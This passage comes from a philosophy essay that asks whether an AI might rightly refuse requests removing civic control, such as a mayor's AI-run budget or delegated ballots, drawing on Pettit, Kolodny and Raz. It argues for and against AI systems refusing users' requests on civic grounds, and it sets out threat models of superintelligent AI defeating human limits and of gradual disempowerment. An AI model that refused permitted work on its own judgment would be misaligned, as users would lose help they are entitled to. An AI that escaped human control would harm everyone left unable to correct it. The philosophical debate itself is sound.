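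The argument provides a reason to refuse, but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, a mayor has an interest in being able to put proposals to the council, and a city has an interest in getting competent help with its budget. The argument also depends on the AI recognising which requests remove control.

### The charter case

The mayor's rule would remove contestatory control by excluding the courts, and much disciplinary control by excluding the council. Pettit tests whether such a loss amounts to domination by the government by asking whether people who dislike a decision have reason to think they were merely unlucky, and that the authorities were not hostile or indifferent to them. Suppose the AI closes a resident's local library. If the council could reverse the decision and a court could hear her complaint, she could accept it as tough luck. Under the mayor's rule, she would have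 no way to find out whether the system was biased against her neighbourhood, or to get the decision changed if it was.

The mayor could answer that democracies already take many decisions away from elected politicians. Pettit prefers appointed authorities to elected ones for setting interest rates, organising elections and producing official statistics, because elected officials would be tempted to please their supporters. But he requires these authorities to work transparently, be accountable, and have a restricted domain in which the public interest is clear. A city's whole budget is not such a domain, because setting it means choosing between people who want different things. An AI that prepared the budget for the council to accept or amend would fit his account much better.

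Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, defend government by algorithm, but their defence does not cover the mayor's rule. They argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will of their own, that they reduce officials' discretion, and that they do not share human biases that come from mood, hunger or pride. But they also say that citizens must have equal influence over those who use the algorithms, a condition the mayor's rule fails. Without that influence, they say, the system may simply transmit the will of its makers.

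The strength of the argument depends on how hard the rule would be to repeal. If a later council could cancel it by an ordinary vote, the residents would be somewhat like Andrea, who cannot have the key tonight but can have it tomorrow. If repeal required the AI's agreement, or a majority that nobody could assemble, the residents would not have that control. Andrea also gave away her own key, whereas the mayor would be giving away control that belongs to the residents.

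### The ballot case

The argument is much weaker when a single voter asks her assistant to vote for her. Her fellow citizens keep practically the same control over their officials, so the assistant hardly contributes to anyone's subjection but hers. Like Andrea, she sets the terms and can cancel them, but unlike Andrea she has asked not to know what happens, so she could not tell whether the assistant was following her instructions. This might put her ballot under the arbitrary power of the assistant or its maker. But refusing for that reason would be refusing for her sake, which brings back the charge of paternalism. It also leaves open whether her consent removes the objection.

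A republican has further reasons to worry about the many-voters case. Pettit describes a democratic people as a team with ready-made plans, such as voting out a bad government, in which each member acts expecting the others to do their part. If most voters let assistants cast their ballots without checking the choices, officials will have less reason to fear the voters as a team. A company whose model chose most of the votes could come to control access to public office, even if it never changed a result.

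Pettit values elections mainly because they remind people of their power and give sincere participants a stake in defending the freedoms of information and association on which elections rely. Picking the best candidates matters less to him, and he thinks elections may do it badly. His main reasons support a general policy of not casting secret ballots for people, if enough voters would use the service. They don't show that any particular voter owes it to the others to take part. They also treat voting as a means of controlling officials, so they would lose their force if another institution did that equally well.

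### A friendly master

Republicans have applied the point about benevolent masters to AI far more powerful than a budget system. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much research on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly everything, is about how to ensure that it will care about people. Sparrow argues that success would still leave people enslaved, because they would have their freedom only as long as the AI allowed it, just as a pet may roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

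Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it. On the republican view, a government must give its citizens reasons and must lose power if they remain unconvinced, and their last resort is to overthrow it. But researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it. In that case, people would depend entirely on its willingness to keep listening.

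Sparrow is also not satisfied by a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. He thinks only an AI that was unable to want to harm people would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build these limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to be wrong. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all.

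An AI that will never want to do harm is very hard to distinguish from one that cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allows that an internal limit can reduce domination if it disables the agent in the way a deep-seated neurosis does. A deep enough limit on an AI might meet this standard, though people would then want to know who designed it and who could remove it. The mayor's budget system is less worrying in one respect, because the residents could presumably still switch it off by force. But they would have to break the law to do so, and a free people should have a legal way to change a budget.

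Hamilton argues that some domination by AI already exists. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. The advertising system can change how he behaves without interfering with him, just as a slave adjusts his conduct to a master who never raises a hand. Social media algorithms also give company executives and foreign groups the power to influence elections, and states struggle to hold the companies to account because they operate across borders and change their products quickly. Hamilton calls this digital domination. His cases support the premise that control over software can be power over citizens. But a company that decides what its AI will refuse also has this kind of control, so a defender of refusals has to ask whether refusing is itself an exercise of arbitrary power.

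### Is non-domination only secure non-interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of freedom as non-interference, deny that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They think the problem with a kindly master is that he may well interfere later, and that a person who is very unlikely to suffer interference is about as free as anyone can be. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives near a village and could overpower anyone in it but never would. Pettit's theory seems to imply that the giant dominates the villagers, which many people would find hard to believe.

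Republicans reply that it matters how a person comes to be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts making a master a better person with making him less of a master, and only the second makes his slaves freer. Pettit adds that if an agent might one day gain power over a person, she should worry in proportion to how likely that is, but if the agent already has power over her, she also has a complaint about her present situation, however unlikely the agent is to use that power.

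In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Miikka Jaarte suggests that this further complaint may be about a person's standing as an equal. A woman may know that the man with power over her will never use it, so that she runs no greater risk than anyone else. Her society still treats her as someone whose basic liberties he may take away if he wishes, and this damages her standing. The same reasoning makes the case of the giant less troubling. The villagers' complaint would be mainly against a society that left them without protection, and a law against assault could resolve it without making the giant any weaker.

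The dispute affects how long the AI would have reason to refuse the mayor. If Carter and Kramer are right, the case for refusing depends on how likely the AI is to treat residents badly, and it weakens with every year of fair budgets. It would not disappear quickly, because removing review also removes the usual way of finding and correcting mistakes. If Pettit is right, some reason to refuse remains even after a perfect record. The example of the slave who learns to manage his master supports Pettit, but it concerns a person's whole life, and it is less obvious that a resident suffers a similar loss of standing when software allocates road repairs.

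### Domination without a dominator

Jaarte quotes Pettit's statement that "a dominating party will always be an agent", never merely a system or network. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such agent, since citizens could lose control without anyone taking it from them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, without malice, to save time and money. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a culture that AI systems produce mainly for one another, in which people hardly matter.

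*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment in terms of people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This ability is very close to the contestatory control that republicans want to protect. But Pettit values such control because it prevents anyone from becoming a master, and in this case there may be no potential master.

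Pettit's own reply is that impersonal conditions "facilitate" domination by agents. Poverty, for example, exposes workers to employers they cannot afford to leave. Automation that left citizens with nothing to bargain with could have a similar effect. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the owners of capital and the heads of governments and AI companies will keep their power if alignment succeeds. If that forecast is correct, they will be the agents who dominate citizens without bargaining power.

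The AI systems themselves might also be dominators. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A budget AI could meet that definition without feelings or a personality. But he also holds that a dominator must be aware that it has the means to interfere. It is hard to say whether a budget AI would be aware of this in the relevant sense, though the company that could change its instructions would be.

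Jaarte argues that someone can be dominated even when no single agent has the power to dominate them. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from Bart, who lives by fishing. Waste from either plant alone is harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each threaten to dump their waste unless Bart pays the cost of disposal, $1,000 a month. Bart has to pay one of them, although neither alone could force him to. Jaarte calls the pair a diffuse collective, and argues that Bart's position would be no more degrading if they had acted together. He applies the same idea to investors who separately threaten to move their money abroad, which can force an elected government to abandon its programme.

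Competition over AI could put a city in a similar position if dozens of employers each said they would leave unless it automated its planning decisions. The account fits less well if the employers are losing control too. Alice and Andy have power over Bart that he does not have over them, but in the bleakest versions of gradual disempowerment, no group of people ends up with such power over the rest.

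*Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) avoids this problem by holding that institutions themselves dominate, so that the institution of slavery dominates the slave. Pettit resists any view on which impersonal forces are objectionable merely because nobody has taken charge of them. He says such a view would imply that people ought to regulate unplanned changes in their language. He also denies that states dominate people simply by being inescapable, since the worldwide system of states arose from many independent actions and no agent maintains it. Gradual disempowerment might also arise from many independent actions, with no agent maintaining it.

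If Pettit is right about this, a refusal that protects people only against disempowerment without a dominator is a precaution. It preserves the controls people would need if someone later tried to seize power, so its importance depends on how likely that is. The charter case avoids this weakness because the rule would give final power to an identifiable system that an identifiable company maintains.

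### Is inferiority the real evil?

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) proposes a different account of what is wrong with having a master. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024), he holds that people have claims against inferiority, meaning subordination to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. An unequal relationship is less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope, easy to leave or set within a deeper equality. Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can be someone's superiors in this sense. He considers it close to a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, and says much the same of artificial persons.

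This would change the verdict on the mayor's rule. A resident might reasonably object to standing below a mayor who controlled the budget alone, but if an AI controls it and nobody controls the AI, there may be no one above her. Kolodny's principle of equal influence requires that each person subject to superior power have as much opportunity as any other to influence its use, and this requirement is met if nobody has any influence. His view could still condemn the rule if the AI's decisions were really those of the company's engineers, since he says that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". But his view offers no objection to impartial rule by a machine as such, and Sparrow's pets would have no complaint of inferiority against their owner.

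Kolodny also argues that non-domination is an impossible ideal. Any individual could be overpowered if enough other people joined forces, so if the mere possibility counts as domination, everyone is always dominated. A people strong enough to control the state would also dominate each citizen. This threatens the argument for refusal, because an AI system cannot protect people from a condition they can never escape.

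Pettit replied in *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a New York University seminar in September 2026. He accepts that slavery and caste motivate both ideals, but denies that they favour Kolodny's. Words like "master" and "despot" refer to people with power over others, and those under them complain mainly about that power rather than their own rank. Pettit also argues that Kolodny's account lets goodwill cure inferiority too easily. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On that account, her problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well disposed and regretted having the power. She could even end her subordination by adopting a defiant attitude, so she might be to blame if she didn't. Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law.

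Pettit answers the charge that domination is inescapable by arguing that a group which might form is not yet an agent with power. Hostile customers in a café can dominate a newcomer if each knows that the rest would back an attempt to drive him out, but strangers with no such understanding do not. A democratic people does not dominate its members either, because its shared plans are for controlling the government, not for persecuting an individual. Drivers collectively avoid crashes by following the rules of the road, but this does not give them a collective plan for attacking cyclists. Elena Icardi argues in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force if domination depends on social structures, as the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke holds, and not on the mere possibility of interference.

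Pettit's answer to the charge of inescapability is persuasive, and it helps with the many-voters case. Residents who have kept their own votes are not under the power of every group of neighbours that might combine against them, but a company that knew it could alter thousands of ballots with one update to its model would already have the kind of power he means. His case against replacing domination with inferiority is less decisive, and he claims only limited support for the republican side. Nora's husband is a person, so she probably resents being beneath him as well as being in his power. The mayor's rule separates the two complaints. Kolodny's theory gives no reason to object to an impartial budget machine that nobody controls, though it may be enough for someone who would object only to the people behind the machine.

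## How does Raz ground a duty to protect the conditions of autonomy?

Joseph Raz's theory can explain what residents would lose under an impartial budget machine that nobody controlled. It concerns people's ability to shape their own lives, which they can lose through bad luck as well as through somebody's power. Raz (1939–2022) was a legal and political philosopher who taught at Oxford for most of his career. He began *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) after a publisher suggested in 1980 that he write a book on political theory (Finnis 2025). Textbooks call him a liberal perfectionist. He eventually distanced himself from the label, but it fits the book's claim that governments may promote autonomous lives because autonomy is good for people, and need not stay neutral between ways of life.

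### Three conditions of an autonomous life

*Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner's draft paper on private law, sets out the three conditions that Raz thinks an autonomous life requires. A person needs certain mental abilities, such as being able to reason and carry out a plan. She needs an adequate range of options. She also needs independence, which coercion and manipulation destroy. Meeting these conditions gives her the capacity for autonomy, but she has to use it. If she drifts, never choosing anything significant, she has not lived autonomously.

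Raz illustrates the options condition with two imaginary people. The man in the pit has fallen into a hole with enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but none of his decisions makes much difference to his life. The hounded woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, and she spends all her strength and ingenuity on escaping it. Her decisions matter a great deal, but she can never aim at anything except survival. An adequate range of options must therefore include choices that matter and are not forced by the need to survive.

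In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the case of the man in the pit, whom nobody pushed, to show that independence is not enough for autonomy, because bad luck alone can stop someone from living on his own terms. This makes Raz's account better suited than Pettit's to cases where people are gradually disempowered without a dominator. Wall even argues that it usually makes little difference to the quality of someone's options whether a distant government wrongly removed one or a natural event did.

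Raz offers a rough test, which Wall quotes, of whether a person's options are adequate. People have innate drives to move about, stimulate their senses, use their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. A person's options are adequate if they let her exercise all these capacities throughout her life, and also let her decline to develop any of them. Worthless or immoral options add nothing, because Raz thinks autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this last claim too strong. But anyone who relies on Raz to defend self-government has to show both that being a citizen is worth choosing and that the choice may disappear.

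### Social forms and collective goods

Nobody can be a barrister in a society without courts and a legal profession. Raz thinks that options that seem to need no institutions also depend on them. In his essay "Right-Based Moralities", in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), he points out that a person living outside society could regularly design buildings without being an architect, because architects belong to a recognised profession. Two people can likewise live together without being married. He observed that in many countries same-sex couples could set up home but could not marry, so they had to work out their relationships as they went along.

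Citizenship depends on a social form in the same way. To help govern a city, and not just have opinions about its school budget, a person needs a council that residents can influence, neighbours who argue back, and a common understanding that people who ask questions at public meetings should get answers.

Many social forms are collective goods. Raz calls something a public good if nobody can control how its benefits are distributed, except that each person controls how much she takes up. Some goods are public only because of current technology. For example, a town's water supply is a public good if the pipes do not allow anyone to cut off single households, but new pipes could change that. Others, such as a society's general tolerance, are public because no technology could give the benefit to some members of the society and withhold it from the rest. Raz reserves the term "collective good"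 for the second kind, which he takes to include the existence of a legal profession.

Raz then argues that some collective goods are valuable in themselves. Having acceptable options is part of an autonomous life, so if that life is good in itself, the options are good as ingredients of it. These options depend partly on social conditions, some of which are collective goods. Raz compares these goods to works of art. If paintings enrich a life, they are part of what makes it good, and a drug that caused the same pleasant feelings would not replace them. If citizenship is also an ingredient of a good life, a machine that produced good budgets could not fully replace it. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) extends the options condition to justify conserving the natural environment.

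### A duty that matches nobody's right

In the chapter "The Nature of Rights," Raz (1988) defines a person as having a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. By this definition, people can have an interest in something without having a right to it.

Every resident of a town has an interest in the town being tolerant, cultured and prosperous. Raz doubts that one resident's interest is enough to oblige everyone else to make it so, because maintaining a collective good affects most of the population and limits what they may do. He says he has a strong interest in preserving the historic character of Oxford but no right to it, even if preserving it conflicts with nobody's interests. A right must be able to defeat certain opposing considerations if they arise, and his interest is not strong enough to do so.

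Many people's interests together can, however, ground a right that one person's interest cannot. Raz argues that Yasser Arafat, as a Palestinian, had an interest in Palestinian self-determination but no personal right to it, and that the interests of many Palestinians together grounded a right that belonged to the people as a group. Raz is similarly inclined to say that a government has a duty to pursue tolerance, culture and the like, based on everyone's interests taken together and on the fact that governments are special institutions with limited functions and powers. The book's chapter *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986) concludes that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights. One duty in the book is to provide everyone in a society with an adequate range of valuable options.

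On this account, a resident who regrets that her neighbours have lost interest in politics has no claim against any of them, but somebody may still have a duty to keep citizenship available. Hassoun (2014), in *Raz on the Right to Autonomy*, objects that unless Raz limits his account of rights, his argument against a right to autonomy also counts against almost every other supposed right. Hassoun adds that the traditional way of limiting the account would give people a right to autonomy after all. If Hassoun is correct, an AI's refusal might protect claims that particular residents hold, which would make the refusal easier to defend.

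### How civic roles could decay

Suppose most residents of a city let AI systems do their political thinking. The role of citizen could then decay in stages. Residents who rely on assistants stop reading about the council, so the local newspaper drops its council reporter. Candidates tailor their campaigns to the assistants and hold fewer debates. Residents who still want to follow politics have less to read, fewer people to argue with and little chance of persuading anybody, so some of them give up too. Their children never see an adult take part. Someone in a place without architects could design buildings but would have no profession to join. Voting becomes similar, because elections continue after most of the shared practices that made voting part of a citizen's role have gone.

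Juries could decay faster, because each juror has a much larger share in the result. In a jury of twelve, a juror who adopts an assistant's view of the evidence hands over a twelfth of the decision. If several do so, the jurors end up comparing their assistants' advice, and lawyers begin to write their speeches to persuade the software. A legislature might then doubt that it needs twelve people to relay a machine's opinion. However, courts commonly forbid jurors to consult outside sources, a protection the other roles lack.

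Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a forest but is short of time, and asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment may serve her well if it reflects her views. But if thousands of comments arrive this way, officials can no longer judge how many people care, and they may discount even the comments that residents wrote themselves. A local organiser, who depends on residents to turn up and speak, then loses first her influence and then her volunteers, and nobody learns to organise by helping her.

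These sequences are conjectures, and people could interrupt them at several points. But roles do sometimes decay while keeping their names. Penner thinks managerial changes over the last generation have degraded the roles of teacher and student in British and American universities.

### How often people hand over judgment

Each of these sequences begins with many people handing over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence of how often this happens, drawn from 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

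Two of the scales concern delegation. One covers moral judgments that users leave to the AI, and the other covers decisions and actions that involve a user's values. On the second scale, regularly delegating significant but isolated decisions rates as moderate, and handing over many decisions across different areas of life rates as severe.

| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
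| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential from delegated moral judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential from delegated decisions and actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
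| The same, in conversations about society and culture | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe delegation is rare, but if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues use as a conservative assumption, each kind would still occur between 10,000 and 100,000 times daily. The study probably underestimates actual harm, because its method could detect harm only when users revealed it in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

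These figures are only loosely related to civic life. The "society and culture" category comes closest, but its 5 percent includes both delegation and false beliefs, and it covers much besides politics. When users delegated decisions and actions, careers were the most common subject after personal relationships. The results show that some people readily let an AI decide things that matter to them, but they don't measure how many would let it vote for them.

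The study also leaves out much of what Raz cares about. It measures whether people are empowered within their situation, and Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be, if she understands her circumstances and acts from her own values. By that standard, the man in the pit might be fully empowered, but Raz objects to the pit itself because it leaves the man without adequate options. A city could therefore do well on the study's measures while its civic options disappeared, as long as its residents saw this clearly and did not mind.

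### One delegation and many

In a hypothetical city of 10,000 voters, the council stays responsive while at least 2,000 of them follow its work closely enough to notice bad decisions and vote accordingly. At present 3,000 do.

If one of the 3,000 hands her political judgment to an assistant, 2,999 remain and the council behaves as before. Another 999 people can do the same without any effect, but the next brings the number down to 1,999, and the council stops being responsive. If 1,500 people delegate, each of them can truthfully say that the result would have been the same if she hadn't, even though together they made the council unresponsive.

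Voters rarely know how close they are to the threshold. Suppose each of the 3,000 has a 30 percent chance of delegating, independently of the others. About 2,100 will probably keep following the council, and any one voter's choice has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. If the chance of delegating is one in three, about 2,000 will probably remain, and a voter's chance of deciding the outcome rises to roughly 1.5 percent. That is a serious risk when 10,000 people would suffer the loss. So a voter can have a reason of her own to keep following politics, but in this example the reason is strong only when the council is close to becoming unresponsive.

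A company that sets one rule for all its users faces a different choice. Suppose that 1,500 of the 3,000 ask its assistant to take over. Refusing one of them raises the number of followers from 1,500 to 1,501 at most, which achieves nothing. Refusing all of them could raise it to 3,000, so the rule can protect something that no single refusal could, even though it consists entirely of individual refusals.

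Whether it does depends on how people react. The council needs 500 of the 1,500 to go back to following its work, which would bring the total to 2,000. If only 400 do, the total is 1,900, and the company has turned away 1,500 people for nothing. A company with a small share of the market may be unable to succeed. If it serves 30 percent of those who want to delegate, it can refuse only 450. Even if all 450 go back, the total reaches only 1,950 while its competitors keep accepting.

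The rule is also crude, because it makes the assistant refuse 1,500 people to get 500 of them to pay attention. A short monthly summary of the council's decisions would work as well if a third of the 1,500 read it and were ready to change their instructions to the assistant. Real councils also have no exact threshold. If responsiveness declines gradually, each delegation does a little damage, and a rule still affects far more of the total damage than one voter can.

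The charter case requires no such arithmetic, because a single document would bring about the whole loss.

The illustration resembles Raz's account of collective goods. One resident's interest in a responsive council is too weak to impose a duty on the other 9,999 voters, and one voter's delegation is too small to do much harm. Many such interests and delegations together do matter, so a duty to protect the council makes most sense for a body that can act for many people at once, such as the governments Raz names. An AI company can also act on that scale, but this does not show that it has the duty.

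### Social forms that die and social forms that begin

The loss of a social form does not prove that anyone has done wrong. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around family farming when market pressures drive family farms out of business. He may be unable to commit himself to anything else in the same way, so he may no longer have an adequate range of options. Wall agrees that he has an interest in the survival of family farming, but he has a claim to it only if that interest is strong enough, weighed against other people's, to justify imposing duties on them. A society may decide that it isn't, though Wall thinks it should then admit that it is sacrificing some people's autonomy. The local organiser whose volunteers now rely on AI assistants is in a similar position, because the volunteers have no duty to give her their time.

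A defender of refusals needs to explain why losing citizenship would be worse than losing family farming. Raz's test for an adequate range of options gives little help. Wall notes that the Old Order Amish seem to pass it, since their way of life exercises the body, the affections and the mind, although he denies that their range of options is adequate. A city without active citizens might also pass, because its residents could exercise the same capacities at work, in sport and in their families. Wall also discusses a rival approach, which lists the areas of life in which everyone needs choices. One such list includes political activity and taking part in self-governing groups, so a city without active citizens would lack something essential by that standard. But the list reflects what liberal thinkers have tended to agree on, and it will not persuade someone who doubts that politics belongs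 there.

Raz's test also poses a problem for refusals because it requires that people be able to decline to develop any of their capacities. The duty he describes is to keep citizenship available, and people may still ignore it. The voter in the ballot case turns down an option that she and everyone else still have, so the duty gives her assistant no reason to refuse her request, except as part of a rule for many voters.

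AI might also create new social forms. Same-sex marriage, Raz's 1984 example of an option that many societies lacked, now exists in dozens of countries. Residents might develop a practice of directing their assistants together, for instance by meeting monthly to argue about what the assistants should ask of the council and to review the assistants' work. People who cannot attend evening meetings or read long planning documents might be able to take part for the first time. A company that refused all civic delegation could prevent such a practice from developing.

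Wall stresses that a society that supports autonomy must both protect the ways of living people have built their lives on and leave room for new ones. He suspects that these aims conflict so much that no range of options is adequate for every member of a modern society. This is a reason to be cautious about broad refusals, but it does little to defend the arrangement in the ballot case, because a voter who never learns how her assistant voted can't discuss its choice with her neighbours or correct it.

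### Who has the duty?

Even if someone has a duty to keep citizenship available, that duty may not fall on an AI company. Raz notes that one can know every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community must provide it. Further principles of responsibility have to settle who must. He assigns governments a duty to pursue collective goods partly because of their special role, which companies do not share.

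Penner adds that society, rather than the law or the state, creates most of the valuable options Raz has in mind, such as occupations, friendships and games. The state supports them mainly by providing education and health care. A government worried about civic life could likewise teach children how the council works or pay for local reporting, without restricting AI. Penner's point applies less well to jurors and voters, whose roles exist because the law defines them. A legislature can protect those roles directly, as it does by banning the sale of votes.

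Raz's discussion of open government suggests how an AI company might acquire a duty. He thinks that in modern states with enormous bureaucracies, the right to political participation requires governments to publish their plans before a decision and their reasons afterwards. English law did not require this when he wrote, but he held that governments already had a moral duty to do it, and that Parliament or the courts had grounds to make it a legal one. More generally, he thinks rights can generate new duties as circumstances change. If mass delegation to AI threatened political participation, the same reasoning could support a new law on what assistants may do for voters. It gives less support to a company that writes such a rule by itself.

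A company might still have a more limited duty that needs no legislation. Raz thinks that if he owned a Van Gogh painting, he would have a duty not to destroy it, even though nobody would have a right that he preserve it, because everyone owes respect to the values that give meaning to human life. If self-government is one of those values, companies and private individuals owe it respect too. Because this duty only forbids destruction, it would not require an AI company to maintain a city's interest in politics. It could give the company a reason not to draft the mayor's rule, which would abolish the residents' part in deciding the budget. It hardly applies to filling in one voter's ballot, which leaves everyone else's citizenship intact. The many-voters case is harder, because no single ballot destroys anything, but the company, unlike any of the voters, can know how many ballots it is filling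 in.

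## Is declining to help a form of coercion?

Even if an AI company has some duty to protect civic life, it is not entitled to use every means of doing so. Raz thought governments could act for any valid moral reason, but he restricted their use of coercion, which roughly means controlling what people do by force or threats. Under his theory, a coercive refusal is permissible only to prevent harm, but a refusal that is not coercive needs much less justification.

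### Raz's harm principle

Mill's harm principle holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Readers usually take harming someone to mean making that person worse off. Raz keeps the principle but defines harm more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his definition, "To harm a person is to diminish his prospects", and explains that he means prospects of living autonomously.

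The definition covers omissions. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes a passage in which Raz says that people harm someone when they deny her something she is due, leaving her worse off than she should be, even if she is no worse off than before. A town that never opens a school leaves its children no worse off than before, but it harms them if it owes them an education.

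Raz holds that a government harms people when it fails in its duty to provide adequate options, so it may use some coercion to carry out that duty. He regards taxation as coercive, for example, and thinks it is justified only as far as it protects and promotes autonomy for all. On the usual reading of Mill, it is hard to see why a man who has injured nobody should have to pay for other people's schooling. Raz can answer that those people would suffer harm without it. He also lets a government restrict someone's autonomy now so that she has more of it later, which Mill would not accept for a competent adult.

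On this account, the mayor's rule could harm the residents even if their services improved, provided they are owed a say in the budget. But a refusal can also harm people. Suppose a blind voter can mark her ballot only through an assistant, and the city has promised her that help. If the assistant refuses, she is worse off than she should be.

Tahzib points out that, under Raz's definition, the harm principle adds very little to the argument. The residents are harmed by being denied a say only if they are owed one, so the harm cannot be used to show that they are owed it. A defender of seat-belt laws can likewise claim that the government has a duty to protect people from their own weaknesses, and that neglecting this duty would harm them. An inquisitor could claim the same about protecting people from damnation. Tahzib suggests excluding the inquisitor by requiring that the underlying moral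 theory be at least minimally plausible, but the conclusion would still depend almost entirely on that theory. A defender of protective refusals who relies on Raz must therefore argue directly that people are owed a share in governing themselves.

### Two complaints against coercion

Raz objects to coercion because it subjects one person's will to another's, which expresses domination and disrespect. He also objects that criminal penalties are a "global and indiscriminate invasion of autonomy". Prison removes the option the law was meant to close, but it also cuts the prisoner off from his family, his work and most of public life.

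The complaint about penalties applies to some penalties more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jermaine Pennant, a footballer who played in England's top division with an electronic tag under his sock after a drink-driving conviction. He still had plenty of valuable options. Raz accepts that some penalties are less severe than prison, but says that in practice coercion cannot restrict a person's bad choices without also interfering with other choices.

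The complaint about wills is also meant to cover mild coercion. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains it by comparing two people who face identical choices, one because someone interfered and the other because of natural conditions. For Raz, the interference always invades autonomy, while the natural conditions may not. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* accordingly calls his account of autonomy deeply relational. Raz adds that coercion and manipulation usually reduce people's options or distort their decisions, so people have come to see them as signs of contempt even when the effects are negligible. There are exceptions, such as keeping someone from stepping in front of a car.

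An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* asks why these complaints should rule out coercion against harmless wrongs but not against harm. If being forced is insulting, it may be insulting in both cases. Raz replies that preventing harm protects somebody's autonomy, which can make up for the autonomy coercion takes away, while suppressing a harmless wrong brings no such gain. The entry answers that if high-stakes gambling is worthless, and its availability draws people away from the families and jobs they care about most, removing it might leave them more autonomous. Someone might say the same about a service that casts people's votes, but would need evidence that people who used it came to regret what they had given up.

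### Promoting the good without force

Raz allows governments to promote good ways of living, and even to eliminate repugnant options, as long as they do not use coercion against options that are merely worthless. For example, a city could hold its council meetings at more convenient times. It is not always clear what counts as coercion. Robert Adams thinks a government may raise tobacco taxes because this discourages smoking without coercion, while Raz counts taxation itself as coercive.

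Raz's complaint that penalties lack precision hardly applies to an ordinary refusal. An assistant that declines to vote on someone's behalf withholds only that service and can still help her with everything else. This precision would be lost if a company closed the accounts of people who made such requests, or if its model refused to discuss anything that mentioned a ballot.

It is harder to say whether a refusal subjects the voter's will to the company's. Declining to act as another person's instrument does not in itself give someone control over that person. The voter can still stay at home on election day, which the company may like even less than her original plan. It would be different if the assistant refused to finish her tax return until she had voted in person. The company would then be using her need for one thing to make her do another, and Raz's complaint would apply.

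### Worse off than what?

The tax return example resembles the cases most philosophers of coercion have in mind. In an influential 1969 article, Robert Nozick analysed coercion as a kind of successful threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, his account requires that one person tell another that a certain choice will bring an unwelcome consequence, and that the other avoid that choice partly for this reason. A plain refusal is not such a threat, because it makes no demand and attaches no penalty to anything the user might do.

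A conditional refusal is harder to classify. In *Coercion*, Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off. To tell them apart, we need to know what would have happened otherwise, which philosophers call the baseline. The statistical baseline is what normally happens, and the moral baseline is what ought to happen. The two baselines coincide for a robber's victim, because people are not normally shot for keeping their money and ought not to be.

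The two baselines diverge in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day, the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick uses the baseline the slave would prefer, and concludes that the proposal is a threat.

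The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes another of Nozick's examples, this one about withheld help. A drug dealer tells an addicted customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults somebody. Without the drugs, the customer would be worse off than he normally is, but arguably not worse off than he ought to be, since nobody owes him illegal drugs. On Nozick's test, the dealer's proposal is a threat because the customer would rather go on buying as usual.

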